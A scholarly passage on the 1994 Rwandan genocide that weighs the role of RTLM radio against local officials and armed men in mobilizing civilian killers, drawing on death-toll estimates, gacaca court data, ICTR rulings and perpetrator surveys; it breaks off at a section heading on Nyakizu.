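# Local authorities and radio in mobilizing participation in the Rwandan genocide

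## Rwanda's administration, its radio stations and the genocide of 1994

Between April and July 1994 the government of Rwanda, a central African country of about 7.4 million people, led a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Soldiers and party militias began the massacres, but they were too few to reach every Tutsi household. Perhaps 200,000 Hutu civilians, and by some estimates many more, joined attacks on people who were often their neighbours. Scholars disagree about why these civilians took part. Some assign a large, or at least measurable, share of the blame to the radio station RTLM (Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines), which Hutu hardliners founded in 1993. Others, working mostly from interviews with perpetrators, put more weight on local officials, armed men, fear of the war and pressure from neighbours.

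### The war and the seizure of the state

Hutu made up roughly nine tenths of the population and Tutsi most of the rest, but Tutsi had historically formed the ruling elite. A revolution between 1959 and 1962 brought Hutu politicians to power as Belgian rule ended, and repeated violence drove hundreds of thousands of Tutsi into neighbouring countries. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of about four thousand men, most of them sons of those refugees, invaded from Uganda.

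The invasion put Tutsi inside Rwanda under suspicion. According to *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers* (McDoom 2005), a study of four rural communities, the army faked an attack on the capital, Kigali, and the authorities then arrested about 8,000 people. In 1993, soldiers and villagers burned a Tutsi family of seven alive near one of the four communities, which was in the north, close to the front.

President Juvénal Habyarimana and the RPF signed a peace agreement at Arusha, in Tanzania, in August 1993. It provided for a transitional government. The United Nations sent a poorly resourced peacekeeping force to help install that government, but the installation was repeatedly postponed. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane as it prepared to land in Kigali. Within hours the Presidential Guard and other elite units were killing Tutsi and Hutu opponents in the capital, and within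 days hardliners had taken over the state and formed an interim government. Fellow officers later identified Colonel Bagosora as the man who launched the killing, according to *The Organization*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's 1999 history of the genocide.

The hardliners did not control the whole administration at first. Some officials kept arresting attackers until mid-April, when the interim government dismissed the most successful of them, the prefect of Butare. Soldiers or police later executed him. Human Rights Watch records that the government removed several dozen more administrators in May and June. Before 6 April, the Interahamwe, the youth militia of Habyarimana's party, and its allies had about two thousand trained men in Kigali and fewer elsewhere. While the government was removing officials, the militias' national total rose to between twenty and thirty thousand. The RPF,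 which had resumed the war, won in July and swore in a new government on the 19th. The interim government fled to Zaire, and some two million Rwandans also left the country.

### The number of dead

Scholars usually estimate the Tutsi death toll by subtracting the number of survivors from the number of Tutsi living in Rwanda in early April 1994. Both numbers are uncertain. The 1991 census counted 597,459 Tutsi, or 8.4 per cent of Rwandan citizens, but registers that local officials kept in the 1980s give a share closer to 11 per cent. Many Tutsi probably told census takers they were Hutu to escape discrimination, but could not easily have told the same thing to an official who lived among them.

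McDoom (2020), in *Contested Counting*, estimates that 491,000 to 522,000 Tutsi were killed, nearly two thirds of those in the country, by subtracting 278,000 to 309,000 survivors from a population of about 800,000. Verpoorten (2020), in *How Many Died in Rwanda?*, starts from almost the same population, 812,000, but accepts only 150,000 to 250,000 survivors, which gives 562,000 to 662,000 killed. The estimates therefore differ almost entirely because of the number of survivors. McDoom relies on a 2006 government survivor census. Verpoorten suspects that such counts are too high, because a fund for survivors gave people a reason to register and because Tutsi returning from exile may have been included. This seems reasonable, and local studies in three heavily Tutsi prefectures found that only about a quarter of Tutsi survived. Human Rights Watch's early estimate of 507,000 killed falls within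 McDoom's range partly by luck, since it used both a lower starting population and a lower number of survivors.

Estimates outside this range are harder to defend. McDoom points out that the Rwandan government's count of 1,074,017 dead, about 94 per cent of them Tutsi, would require a Tutsi population of some 1.3 million before the genocide. The political scientists Christian Davenport and Allan Stam have suggested that between 206,000 and 376,000 Tutsi died, but they start from a Tutsi population smaller than even the 1991 census found.

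Hutu died as well. The attackers killed Hutu opposition politicians and people who protected Tutsi, and the RPF killed civilians as it advanced. Robert Gersony, a UN consultant who investigated in 1994, estimated that the RPF killed 25,000 to 45,000 people between April and August. Human Rights Watch thinks this figure may include some combat deaths. McDoom treats it as a lower bound because Gersony visited only 41 of the country's 145 communes.

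### From prefect to cell head

Rwanda had an unusually dense administration for a poor farming country. In *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, Straus (2004) worked out the number of administrative units from an old decree and later additions. Dividing the 1994 population by his numbers gives roughly how many people each official was responsible for.

| Level | Number in 1994 | Head | People per unit |
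|---|---|---|---|
| Prefecture | 11 | Prefect | about 670,000 |
| Commune | 145 | Bourgmestre | about 51,000 |
| Sector | about 1,510 | Councillor | about 4,900 |
| Cell | about 6,300 | Cell head | about 1,200 |

The 87 cells that McDoom surveyed ranged from 174 to 2,902 residents. Below the cell was one more figure, the *nyumbakumi*, who looked after a block of ten households.

A prefect took orders from the Ministry of the Interior, passed them to the bourgmestres and expected written reports back. He could call his bourgmestres to meetings and ask for police reinforcements, though in 1994 he did not always get them. He also checked their figures. In early May 1994, a month into the genocide, the prefect of Kibuye reviewed the previous year's population returns and found that one commune had reported an increase of 52 Tutsi women and girls when the correct figure was 53.

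The bourgmestre, an appointed official, had the most direct power over ordinary people. He could summon residents to communal work and use a small communal police force to make arrests. He controlled the distribution of land, which farmers badly wanted and could seldom get. He could also threaten his councillors with sanctions and remove those who neglected their duties. In one southern commune he earned about a hundred dollars a month, according to Human Rights Watch, enough to live far more comfortably than the farmers around him.

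The bourgmestre also oversaw the commune's records of births, deaths and movements, and its issuing of identity cards, which stated each person's ethnic group, and the travel permits that people sometimes needed. During the genocide, these records and documents could determine whether someone lived. When neighbours in the commune of Bwakira accused a woman's children of being Tutsi and wanted to kill them, she appealed to the bourgmestre. He traced the family back to a file from 1948, found that the children's great-grandfather had been Hutu, and ruled that no one must harm them.

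Sector councillors carried the bourgmestre's orders to households, checked that people turned out, and could issue temporary papers to someone who had lost a card. Cell heads and *nyumbakumi* knew every resident and made sure no stranger lived there unnoticed. Several times a year they sent population figures to their superiors. As a result, the registers are very useful to demographers, and officials in 1994 knew how many Tutsi lived in each unit. Cell heads drew no state salary until the end of April 1994, when the interim government agreed to pay them. Their power over a neighbour probably came less from any penalty they could impose themselves than from what they could report to the councillor or the bourgmestre.

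Formal rank did not always determine who was in charge. Human Rights Watch found sub-prefects who had more power than their prefects, lieutenants who ignored colonels, and communes where party leaders took over from a bourgmestre who showed no commitment to the killing. A study that attributes mobilization to "local authorities" therefore has to account for men who held no office.

### Umuganda, patrols and roadblocks

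Officials had well-practised ways of assembling people before these were used to organize killing. The main one was *umuganda*, compulsory communal labour that local officials organized. Governments had used the same hierarchy for other campaigns, such as teaching reading, vaccinating children and improving the status of women. An order to attend a meeting or a day's work was therefore ordinary. On 19 April 1994 the bourgmestre of Bwakira told his subordinates to call residents to a series of meetings with whistles and drums, "so that no one will be absent."

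Bourgmestres had also organized night patrols and roadblocks before the genocide, and not all of them began as a means of hunting Tutsi. In Shyanda, a remote southern community in McDoom's study, the councillor kept up patrols and set up roadblocks after 6 April because residents could see houses burning on nearby hills and did not know who was responsible. Hutu and Tutsi served on them together. On 22 and 23 April, two assistant bourgmestres and some villagers looted and burned Tutsi homes in neighbouring sectors under the pretext of a night patrol.

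After officials turned these duties against Tutsi, they ran them much as before. Councillors went from house to house to sign up all adult men, or posted rosters where public notices usually hung. The men at one checkpoint in Bwakira agreed in writing to refuse bribes, stay sober and form teams, each with a leader and its own patrol day. Officials also used *umuganda* to bury the bodies. Economists have since tried to test whether *umuganda* itself raised civilian participation.

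Some patrols attacked people and others never did, so not every man who served on one was a killer. A good part of the disagreement over the number of perpetrators comes from which patrol members researchers count.

### RTLM and Radio Rwanda

Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans, and the two important stations were both national. Rwanda had between 30 and 60 independent newspapers, but few reached the countryside, where many people could not read, and television sets were rare.

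Radio Rwanda belonged to the state. RTLM, nominally private, went on air in July 1993, a month before the Arusha agreement, and broadcast until the RPF took power in July 1994. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott 2014) reports that RTLM's founders came from Hutu Power, a coalition of hardliners from across the political parties, and that Habyarimana was one of the station's strongest backers. One founder, Ferdinand Nahimana, had earlier directed the agency that regulated the mass media; at RTLM he wrote editorials and gave journalists scripts to read. Félicien Kabuga, a wealthy businessman, helped organize the station. He also imported thousands of machetes in 1993 and early 1994, and in late April 1994 he started a fund to support the militia. Because some of the same people supported both the broadcasts and the men on the roadblocks, it is harder to separate the effects of the two.

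RTLM quickly became the most popular station in the country. Listeners trusted its news and doubted Radio Rwanda's, partly because the state station had said little about the progress of the war. On the morning after the president's death, Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music while RTLM reported what was happening. RTLM was also more extreme, and during the genocide it openly called for the extermination of the Tutsi. But Radio Rwanda was not neutral either. Human Rights Watch quotes a Hutu Power politician who told its listeners that the Tutsi were going to exterminate them. How far RTLM's signal carried across such a hilly country is disputed.

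Not all officials welcomed RTLM. The bourgmestre of Nyamabuye, in Gitarama prefecture, discouraged people from listening to it. On 18 April he and his colleagues, who were still resisting the genocide, asked the interim government to end the station's incitement, and the prime minister responded with a speech about national unity.

### The gacaca courts and the number of perpetrators

The new government arrested suspects faster than it could try them. About 120,000 people filled prisons built for 45,000. In November 1994 the country had 12 prosecutors and 244 judges left, and by 2000 the ordinary courts had dealt with only a few thousand cases. In 2001 the government therefore adapted *gacaca*, an old form of village hearing, to try genocide suspects. Communities elected more than 250,000 lay judges, who investigated the crimes themselves and heard cases without lawyers. The gacaca courts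 started as a pilot in 2002, began issuing judgments in 2005, and closed in 2012.

Nyseth Brehm, Uggen and Gasanabo (2014), in *Genocide, Justice, and Rwanda's Gacaca Courts*, describe the three categories that the courts eventually used:

- Category 1 covered planners and organizers, officials and leaders who took part or incited others, and people accused of rape or sexual torture.
- Category 2 covered those who killed or meant to kill, including "notorious murderers", together with torturers and accomplices.
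- Category 3 covered crimes against property.

An earlier law, passed in 1996, used four categories and placed notorious murderers in the first, so totals by category depend partly on the law in force. The first category also mixes militia leaders with office-holders. Under the 1996 law, it included people in authority at every level down to the cell, so both a cell head who led an attack and an Interahamwe commander would have belonged to it.

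Across the three categories the courts completed 1,958,634 cases, about two thirds of them for property crimes. Statistical research on participation uses the cases of violent crime. Yanagizawa-Drott's data contain about 77,000 people prosecuted in the first category and 432,000 in the second, roughly 509,000 in all. That total equals about 40 per cent of the roughly 1.26 million Hutu men of working age in the 1991 census, though some of those prosecuted were women, boys or old men.

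Straus arrived at a much lower number, between 175,000 and 210,000. He counted as a perpetrator anyone who joined an attack meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian, which left out looters and patrol members who attacked nobody. In 2002 he interviewed 210 prisoners who had confessed and received sentences, chosen at random in most of the 15 prisons he visited, and asked how many people had taken part in their attack and from how many cells they came. The average was 22 attackers per cell. He judged that genocide had occurred in 133 communes, with about 44 cells each:

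22 attackers × 5,852 cells = 128,744 people

Straus raised his figure from 22 to 30–35 attackers per cell over the whole period because groups changed from day to day. He then added 10,000 soldiers and other armed men, and made a small deduction for communes with few Tutsi or an early RPF victory. The increase per cell is the weakest step, since he knew of no systematic way to calculate it and relied on his judgement from fieldwork. Even so, the prosecution total would require about 85 attackers in every cell, well beyond any adjustment he considered.

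Much of the gap arises because the figures count different things. Court records list cases, and one person could face several, in different places or for different crimes. Many of the accused were also acquitted. The courts convicted in 88 per cent of first-category cases but only 63 per cent of second-category ones. Applying those rates to the 509,000 gives a rough estimate of 340,000 convictions. The law also covered crimes from October 1990 to December 1994, whereas Straus counted only the period from 6 April to 19 July 1994.

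The best check on both figures is *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023), which matched the records of about 1.6 million trials to individuals. It counted between 229,069 and 234,155 people found guilty of a violent offence, a little above Straus's range and less than half the number of prosecutions. The courts certainly missed some perpetrators and convicted some innocent people, but the close agreement between two such different methods is fairly strong evidence that the true number was nearer to 200,000 than to half a million. Prosecution counts can still show where participation was heavier, as long as the degree of overcounting in each place was unrelated to radio reception or local officials.

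Some of those 200,000 or so killed far more people than others. The prisoners in Straus's sample admitted to killing an average of 0.7 people each. If 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate, they would account for about a quarter of 500,000 deaths, and some 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and especially zealous civilians would account for the rest. Straus offered this calculation only as an illustration, and prisoners had good reason to understate what they had done.

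## The case that RTLM moved its listeners to kill

Several people who witnessed the genocide or investigated it afterwards concluded that RTLM was a major reason why so many civilians took part. *The Media and the Rwanda Genocide* (Thompson 2007) collects chapters by many of them. Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN peacekeepers, puts the view most strongly. He writes that the organizers created RTLM to "demonize the Tutsi, lay the groundwork, then literally drive on the killing". He remembers killers holding a machete in one hand and a radio in the other, and says that in some villages radio was like the voice of God. He repeatedly asked for the means to jam the station, but his superiors refused. American defence officials estimated that jamming it from an aircraft would cost about $8,500 an hour and advised against it.

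Dallaire could see the roadblocks in Kigali but was less able to judge what the broadcasts did in the countryside. His mission could barely follow programmes in Kinyarwanda, the national language, and in the first days of the killing he relied on a politician hiding in his headquarters to translate them. Other contributors say more about how radio might have turned listeners into killers, and they describe several processes.

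### Hatred and fear

RTLM's staff took most of their message from others. Mary Kimani, a journalist who covered the trial of the station's founders, points out that the extremist newspaper *Kangura* had been popularizing the vocabulary of the genocide since 1990, including "work" for killing. RTLM carried these ideas to people who could not read. From October 1993 its announcers repeated that Tutsi were foreigners, that they held too much wealth and power, and that they were plotting to attack. That month Tutsi officers in neighbouring Burundi killed the country's first Hutu president with a bayonet, and RTLM falsely reported that they had castrated him. Alison Des Forges, a historian who wrote Human Rights Watch's account of the genocide, thinks the station invented this detail to remind Hutu that some Tutsi kings had castrated defeated rulers.

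The French historian Jean-Pierre Chrétien gives as much weight to the broadcasts' justification of the killing as to their hatred. Announcers described the Hutu as the "majority people", whose numbers gave them the right to rule, and the massacres as the majority's defence against a small feudal clique. Some compared the killing to the French Revolution. Chrétien links the method to a French training handbook on propaganda, which inspired a note that researchers found in Butare. One technique was the "accusation in a mirror", in which a propagandist accuses the enemy of planning what his own side is about to do. A man who believed that Tutsi were about to exterminate the Hutu could tell himself that killing a Tutsi neighbour was self-defence.

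If this was how RTLM worked, regular listeners should have feared or hated Tutsi more than other Hutu did. Des Forges and Chrétien document the broadcasts in detail, but neither measures what listeners believed before and after hearing them.

### Orders, impunity and threats

Radio could also have influenced people who felt no particular hatred, because it let them know what those in power wanted. Jean Kambanda, the interim prime minister, went on RTLM and called it a key weapon in the war. One official told residents of his area to treat what they heard on the radio as a direct order from him. Other officials waited for reports that RPF supporters had hidden weapons in churches, then pretended to discover weapons they had planted there.

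Radio Rwanda probably did this at least as well as RTLM. It broadcast the interim president's speech at the ceremony where the interim government replaced the prefect of Butare. He told anyone who was not ready to "work" to step aside, and said others should eliminate those who refused. Des Forges treats the two stations together in her account of the genocide, so much of her evidence concerns radio as a tool of government rather than RTLM in particular.

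RTLM's announcers also gave listeners reason to think they would escape punishment, saying that foreign critics would forget any crimes once the Hutu side had won the war. The station's reporters interviewed men at roadblocks, who explained on air what they were doing and why. Des Forges thinks these interviews helped make the killing seem legitimate.

Refusing to take part could be dangerous. According to Kimani, RTLM's staff mocked Hutu who wanted to flee the war and sometimes singled them out to be killed. A man might have joined a patrol out of fear, without believing anything he had heard about Tutsi.

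The authorities sometimes used the station to restrain violence. In early May, shortly before a visit by the UN commissioner for human rights, RTLM told listeners to stop attacking Tutsi. A fall in attacks then would be good evidence that people treated broadcasts as orders, but Des Forges gives no figures.

### Names and places

The broadcasts that named targets are the easiest to connect to particular deaths. On 8 April an announcer sent attackers to the home of a Tutsi businessman, Antoine Sebera. Later broadcasts listed 13 people and where to find them, identified a wooded hill where Tutsi were hiding, and called for attacks on a mosque sheltering Tutsi and on a convoy leaving the Hotel Mille Collines. An announcer once urged men at a Kigali roadblock to kill the Tutsi in an approaching vehicle, and congratulated them on air when he learned that they had done it.

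The anthropologist Darryl Li describes a similar case, in which RTLM gave the number plate of a red van. Men at a checkpoint stopped the van the same day and executed the passengers, who were Hutu dissidents. Georges Ruggiu, a Belgian who broadcast for RTLM in French, admitted to prosecutors that he had once passed on a message from the army about a red Volkswagen, though he did not know what happened to the people in it.

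In cases like the red van, the broadcast probably led to the deaths, since it gave the attackers information they seem to have lacked. But those attackers were already armed and at a roadblock. Militia leaders also used RTLM to call their men to meetings or send them to other parts of the country. This is good evidence that the station directed people who were already killing, particularly in the capital, but it is much less useful for explaining how farmers came to join them.

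### Kimani's count of the broadcasts

Kimani tried to measure how common each kind of message was. She analysed transcripts of 72 RTLM recordings, each one to three hours long. Of these, 56 came from a monitoring group's collection and 16 from the prosecutors' files. She read the transcripts in English and French translation and compared some with the original audio. Two thirds of the 1,249 segments she identified were monologues by the station's own journalists, and 1.5 per cent were news. Kantano Habimana alone accounted for a third of all the broadcasters' appearances.

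She then coded 1,801 instances by subject. The table gives the most common kinds of message and two rarer ones.

| Content | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| RPF atrocities | 294 | 16.3% |
| Encouragement to Hutu to fight or kill | 252 | 14.0% |
| Nothing inflammatory | 238 | 13.2% |
| Direct calls for extermination | 165 | 9.2% |
| Tutsi elsewhere in the region helping those in Rwanda | 127 | 7.1% |
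| The RPF's wish for power over Hutu | 106 | 5.9% |
| Insults to Tutsi and the RPF | 88 | 4.9% |
| Threats to Hutu who sympathized with the RPF or fled | 24 | 1.3% |
| Statements that not all Tutsi were enemies | 16 | 0.9% |

In a separate count of 1,549 instances in which broadcasts targeted someone, about 55 per cent were warnings to watch out for some person or group, and about 15 per cent were instructions to harm or kill someone. Together, the two counts suggest that RTLM's staff spent much more time frightening Hutu about the enemy than threatening Hutu who held back. This fits the first mechanism better than the threats, but frequency is a poor guide to effect, since a single broadcast was enough to get the passengers of the red van killed.

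The results also depend on how Kimani sorted the words that announcers used for the enemy. She counted *Inkotanyi*, a name for RPF fighters, as a reference to the RPF, while *inyenzi*, "cockroaches", could also cover Tutsi civilians. By this count, listeners heard 598 warnings about the RPF and only 164 about Tutsi. But Habimana told listeners that the *Inkotanyi* came from the tiny minority called Tutsi, and Des Forges found that announcers used the terms for fighters and for Tutsi interchangeably. Many of the 598 warnings may well have led listeners to suspect their Tutsi neighbours.

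Kimani concludes that the journalists, rather than the officials and other guests they interviewed, were responsible for most of the incitement. They were, but mainly because they did most of the talking. There was no guest for 75.1 per cent of the inflammatory statements, almost the same as the 74.9 per cent for the whole sample. Journalists made a larger share of the direct calls for extermination, about 87 per cent, but only about 64 per cent of the appeals for all Hutu to take part. Guests therefore contributed more than their share of these appeals, which were the messages closest to recruitment.

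*Studying "Radio Machete"* (Richards, Baele and Coan 2019) identifies four weaknesses in research on the broadcasts: it usually covers RTLM alone, draws convenience samples from mismatched databases, relies on translations, and makes little effort to design reliable methods. At least the first three apply to Kimani's study. Her tables also combine broadcasts from before and after 6 April, although researchers disagree about whether the most extreme ones came early enough to set off the killing. Her percentages are best taken as a rough description of the surviving recordings.

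### Listening as part of the day's work

Li thinks much writing on RTLM treats its listeners as machines that carried out whatever they heard. He quotes an earlier book by Chrétien and his colleagues that describes the radio as the tool for giving and receiving orders and the machete as the tool for carrying them out. Rwandans had several stations to choose from, and many told Li they had compared, argued about and doubted them. RTLM was the newest of these stations, so a habit of obeying official radio cannot easily explain its influence. In his view, RTLM ended up "implicating rather than manipulating its listeners".

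He argues that it did this partly by making the killing resemble things people already did. Radio Rwanda had spent decades telling farmers to work hard to develop the nation. RTLM's announcers described patrols, roadblocks and searches in the same terms, and sometimes likened them to *umuganda*, so a man searching his neighbour's field could think of himself as doing his part in a national effort. A missionary who spoke Kinyarwanda recalled that the announcers greeted listeners each morning by asking whether they had started work. They also told listeners that the gains of the 1959 revolution were in danger and that the majority had to defend them.

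The RTLM announcer Noël Hitimana had worked at Radio Rwanda since the late 1970s. Farmers knew him for an early-morning programme in which he greeted sectors and people by name. He continued these greetings at RTLM, but increasingly used them to make threats. A few days before the genocide, he addressed an opposition journalist, Joseph Mudatsikira, in the same friendly style and joked about his death. Mudatsikira was murdered several days later. Li thinks broadcasts like this taught listeners to put the killing before their personal ties, and to denounce others before someone denounced them.

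During the genocide people listened at roadblocks, at home and in bars, sometimes in groups of up to a hundred, and used what they heard to plan the next day. Listeners did not obey everything they heard. A young Tutsi woman told Li about Hutu families who had risked their lives to hide her. Women in the same families enjoyed RTLM and went out to take the belongings of the dead when its announcers encouraged looting.

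A strength of Li's account is that it could be true even if RTLM changed no one's mind, and even if someone recruited the perpetrators in person, as many of them later said. But it is hard to test. Li spoke to about 30 prisoners who had pleaded guilty and about 60 farmers, mostly through interpreters and six years after the events. His own interviews also suggest that officials had a large part in the routine. One survivor said that local men gathered at the government office before spending the day patrolling and killing. A woman awaiting trial recalled that bourgmestres and other educated people explained Ruggiu's French broadcasts to those who could not follow them. If officials were assembling the men anyway, there might have been a daily routine without RTLM.

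### The Media case and the end of the Kabuga case

The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), a UN court in Arusha, examined the broadcasts in the Media case. The defendants were two of RTLM's founders, Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, and Hassan Ngeze, the editor of *Kangura*. On 3 December 2003 the trial judges convicted all three of genocide, conspiracy, incitement and crimes against humanity. Nahimana and Ngeze received life sentences, and Barayagwiza received 35 years.

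The judges found that RTLM had used the history of Tutsi privilege and the fear of an armed uprising to mobilize the population, "whipping them into a frenzy of hatred and violence". After hearing recordings in court, they said that the ridicule and scorn in the announcers' voices had made their words much more powerful. They also thought that radio gave listeners a sense of urgency that print could not.

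On 28 November 2007, the Appeals Chamber narrowed these findings, reversing the conspiracy convictions of all three men and Nahimana's conviction for genocide. The appeal judges agreed that RTLM's broadcasts between 1 January and 6 April 1994 had stirred up ethnic hatred. But they held that the prosecution had not proved that these broadcasts directly called for genocide or contributed substantially to the later killings. They reasoned that the longer the gap between a broadcast and a killing, the more likely it was that something else had caused the killing. Broadcasts from 1993 could not support a conviction for incitement, because the tribunal had no jurisdiction over crimes committed before 1994.

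For the period after 6 April, however, the appeal judges upheld the finding that RTLM had incited genocide and contributed substantially to the killing of Tutsi. They upheld Nahimana's convictions for incitement and persecution because he had failed to stop staff under his authority, but reduced his sentence to 30 years. They cleared Barayagwiza of responsibility for RTLM's broadcasts in this period because the prosecution had not shown that he still controlled the staff. His remaining convictions concerned killings by members of his political party, and the judges reduced his sentence to 32 years.

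The incitement verdict is weak evidence that anyone acted on the broadcasts, because the crime is complete once a speaker has publicly called for genocide. The finding that RTLM contributed to the killing is more relevant, but a court can reach it from a limited number of clear cases, such as attacks on people whom announcers had named. It does not have to decide how many of the roughly 200,000 perpetrators would have stayed at home without RTLM.

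Another trial might have revealed more about how the station operated. Félicien Kabuga, the businessman accused of financing RTLM and running it with others, went on trial in The Hague in September 2022, after more than two decades as a fugitive. He pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argued that he had played little part in the station's operations, according to Africanews' *Who was Felicien Kabuga?* (2026). *Termination of Proceedings in the Case Against Félicien Kabuga* (IRMCT 2026), a statement by the court that took over the ICTR's remaining work, records that the judges heard 24 prosecution witnesses before his health failed. They found him unfit for trial in June 2023 and proposed to keep hearing evidence with no possibility of a conviction. The appeal judges held that the court's rules did not allow this. European states were unwilling to take Kabuga in, and he was too ill to fly to Rwanda.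 He died in custody on 16 May 2026, and the judges ended the case four days later without a verdict.

### Bugesera, March 1992

In Bugesera, an area south of Kigali, killings followed radio broadcasts without the long gap that troubled the appeal judges. This was two years before the genocide, when RTLM did not yet exist. On 3 March 1992 Radio Rwanda repeatedly broadcast a statement, supposedly from a human rights group in Nairobi, warning that Tutsi were about to attack Hutu in Bugesera. Local officials used the warning to persuade Hutu that they had to attack first. Soldiers from a nearby base, members of the Interahamwe and Hutu residents then killed hundreds of Tutsi. Nahimana was in charge of state radio at the time and lost the post after opposition parties gained control of the information ministry.

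Des Forges sees a similar pattern in February 1994. Assassins had killed an opposition politician, and members of his party had lynched a rival leader in revenge. RTLM then falsely warned that the RPF was about to attack Kigali and urged listeners in certain neighbourhoods to protect themselves. Hutu led by militia killed about 70 people there.

The organizers seem to have believed that broadcasts of this kind worked. In 1993 Colonel Bagosora noted in his appointment book that a planned civilian "self-defence" force should use radio. His opinion deserves some weight because he had seen at least one massacre follow a broadcast.

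Still, the sequence in Bugesera cannot show how many people would have killed without the broadcast. Officials, soldiers and militiamen were all active there at the same time, and in February 1994 two political murders had already raised tension in Kigali. Officials had also organized the killing of hundreds of Tutsi in the commune of Kibilira in October 1990, and further massacres followed in early 1991. According to Des Forges, Bugesera was the first time Radio Rwanda directly promoted such killing, so officials had already organized massacres without its direct promotion. To isolate the effect of radio, researchers would need to compare places that differed in what people could hear but were otherwise alike, as Yanagizawa-Drott later tried to do for RTLM.

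## The case that local officials and armed men recruited face to face

When the political scientist Scott Straus began asking killers how they came to take part, there were many theories about why so many Hutu had joined in, including ethnic hatred, poverty, obedience and radio propaganda, but very little systematic evidence about individuals. In *Studying Perpetrators*, Straus (2017) recalls that he expected to meet monsters with a racist understanding of history. The men he met were ordinary in age, education and family life, and most said they had joined the killing after someone approached them in person.

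### Straus's survey of prisoners

The 210 prisoners whose answers Straus used to estimate the number of perpetrators also told him how they had joined. In 2002 only about 6,000 of the people in prison on genocide charges had been sentenced. Straus chose from this group because they had less to gain by lying than people awaiting trial, and because he could check their accounts against court records. He left out convicted prisoners who denied everything, since those he met in a pilot study had told him little about how the killing worked.

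Officials and influential inmates often decide which prisoners a foreign visitor meets. To avoid this, Straus asked each prison for a list of everyone who met his criteria and drew names from it. In ten prisons he used computer-generated random numbers. The other lists were too short for that, so he took every second name in four prisons and all six listed men in the last. He spoke to each man in a private office, with a Rwandan assistant.

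In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus reports that he asked the men directly whether radio had led them to take part in the attacks. Of the 176 who answered, about 85 per cent said no and 15 per cent, or roughly 26 men, said yes. When he asked for the most important reason they had taken part, and the most important reason the genocide had happened, nobody named radio for either.

Many of these men could have listened at home, since about 52 per cent of the 157 who answered a question about radio ownership had a set. United Nations statistics put ownership at less than 10 per cent, but that is a share of the whole population, including wives and children in households with one set. The gap between the two figures therefore does not show that perpetrators were unusually likely to own a radio.

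Radio is absent from the list of main reasons, but this is weaker evidence against its influence than it may seem, because a man for whom radio was the second or third influence could truthfully have named something else. The reasons the prisoners gave included intimidation by other Hutu, fear of the war, revenge, loot and private quarrels. Many also said that "the authorities" had told them to do it, which could include a minister speaking on Radio Rwanda. But when the men described how they had joined, they usually described a meeting with an official, a local notable or a group of violent men.

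### From a small core to a crowd

Straus found a similar sequence in most of the country. After the president's death, local leaders and violent young men formed a core group. In some places they took control almost immediately, while in others moderates held them off for a time. Once in control, the group went through the community recruiting Hutu men. They went to houses, stopped people at markets and in bars, or had an official summon everyone to a meeting. They expected each household to send men. Some of these recruits hunted Tutsi, and others stood at roadblocks or did other work that the leaders called self-defence.

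The ages of the perpetrators fit this account. *The Order of Genocide*, the 2006 book in which Straus published his full results, found that they were mostly in their thirties. *Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide* (2007) relates this to recruitment by household, which followed existing patterns of organization. Prisoners had little reason to lie about their ages. RTLM was especially popular with young people, and younger men in the survey were more likely to say that radio had incited them, so one would expect the killers to be younger if broadcasts had drawn in most of them. This age pattern probably describes farmers better than militiamen, since the survey missed many of the most committed killers.

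The size of the attacks also suggests that someone organized them. Among the 181 men who could estimate the size of their group, the weighted average was 116 people. Nearly half had attacked in groups of more than 30, and about 15 per cent in groups of more than 200. Only one man in the sample said he had acted alone. RTLM could broadcast meeting places to militiamen, but assembling dozens of farmers from neighbouring cells was easier for people who knew where the farmers lived and could notice who had stayed at home.

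The anthropologist Charles Mironko interviewed nearly 100 confessed perpetrators in six prisons in 2000. In his chapter in Thompson's collection, a man held at Gitarama describes how he and his neighbours were recruited. They had at first resisted the Interahamwe. In the nearby commune of Taba, the bourgmestre and the communal police had fought the militia too, and villagers had killed some of its men. But the Interahamwe had guns and eventually won. One afternoon, while the neighbours were waiting on a hill for another fight, men from a nearby place arrived and ordered them to eat a Tutsi's cattle. The visitors took four cows and the neighbours took three. At dawn the visitors came back for another cow, and then they killed the first person.

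The visitors had made the neighbours accomplices in a theft before anyone died, which probably made it harder to refuse the next demand. The prisoner also recalled that he and his neighbours became afraid when the radio station RTLM announced that Tutsi had finished off the Hutu. But by his account, it was armed men who overcame their resistance and drew them into the attacks on Tutsi.

### How officials and soldiers produced attackers

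Prisoners describe recruitment from the viewpoint of the recruits, while Des Forges used letters, minutes of meetings and witness testimony to reconstruct much of it from the organizers' side. According to her history for Human Rights Watch, the organizers needed large crowds of civilians for a few days to carry out massacres, and a smaller number of men who would turn up reliably for weeks to patrol, staff roadblocks and search for survivors.

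Bourgmestres summoned residents as they would have for *umuganda* and brought them to massacre sites, where soldiers or former soldiers usually took command. A bourgmestre could turn out several hundred farmers, but farmers with clubs and bows could not easily overcome a large group of Tutsi who fought back. On 27 April a medical assistant in the commune of Ntyazo wrote to a member of parliament that a group of Tutsi had proved too strong for the local attackers. He asked for a few National Police and four other policemen to help "the population that is fighting with bows."

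This letter is valuable partly because its writer was seeking reinforcements in the middle of the killing and had no reason to invent a story for a court. The bourgmestres' instructions to their subordinates are valuable for the same reason. These documents show that officials called people out and that armed men stood behind the crowds, as the prisoners said years later. The documents are weaker evidence of why people obeyed. Officials also wrote vaguely, telling subordinates to look for "the enemy" without saying what to do with him, and nobody asked them to clarify.

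Soldiers sometimes recruited civilians directly. A foreign witness saw them teaching hesitant young people to kill in the streets of Kigali. When the young people would not strike, the soldiers stoned the victims until the young people were ready to attack. In Kivu and Kinyamakara, two communes in the south-western prefecture of Gikongoro, soldiers or police ordered crowds at markets and people they met on the roads to attack Tutsi. National leaders also sent armed groups across communal boundaries to intimidate Hutu who were holding back. An official's order therefore carried the threat of force as well as the influence of a respected neighbour, because people who refused it might next face armed men.

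### Nyakizu and its bourgmestre

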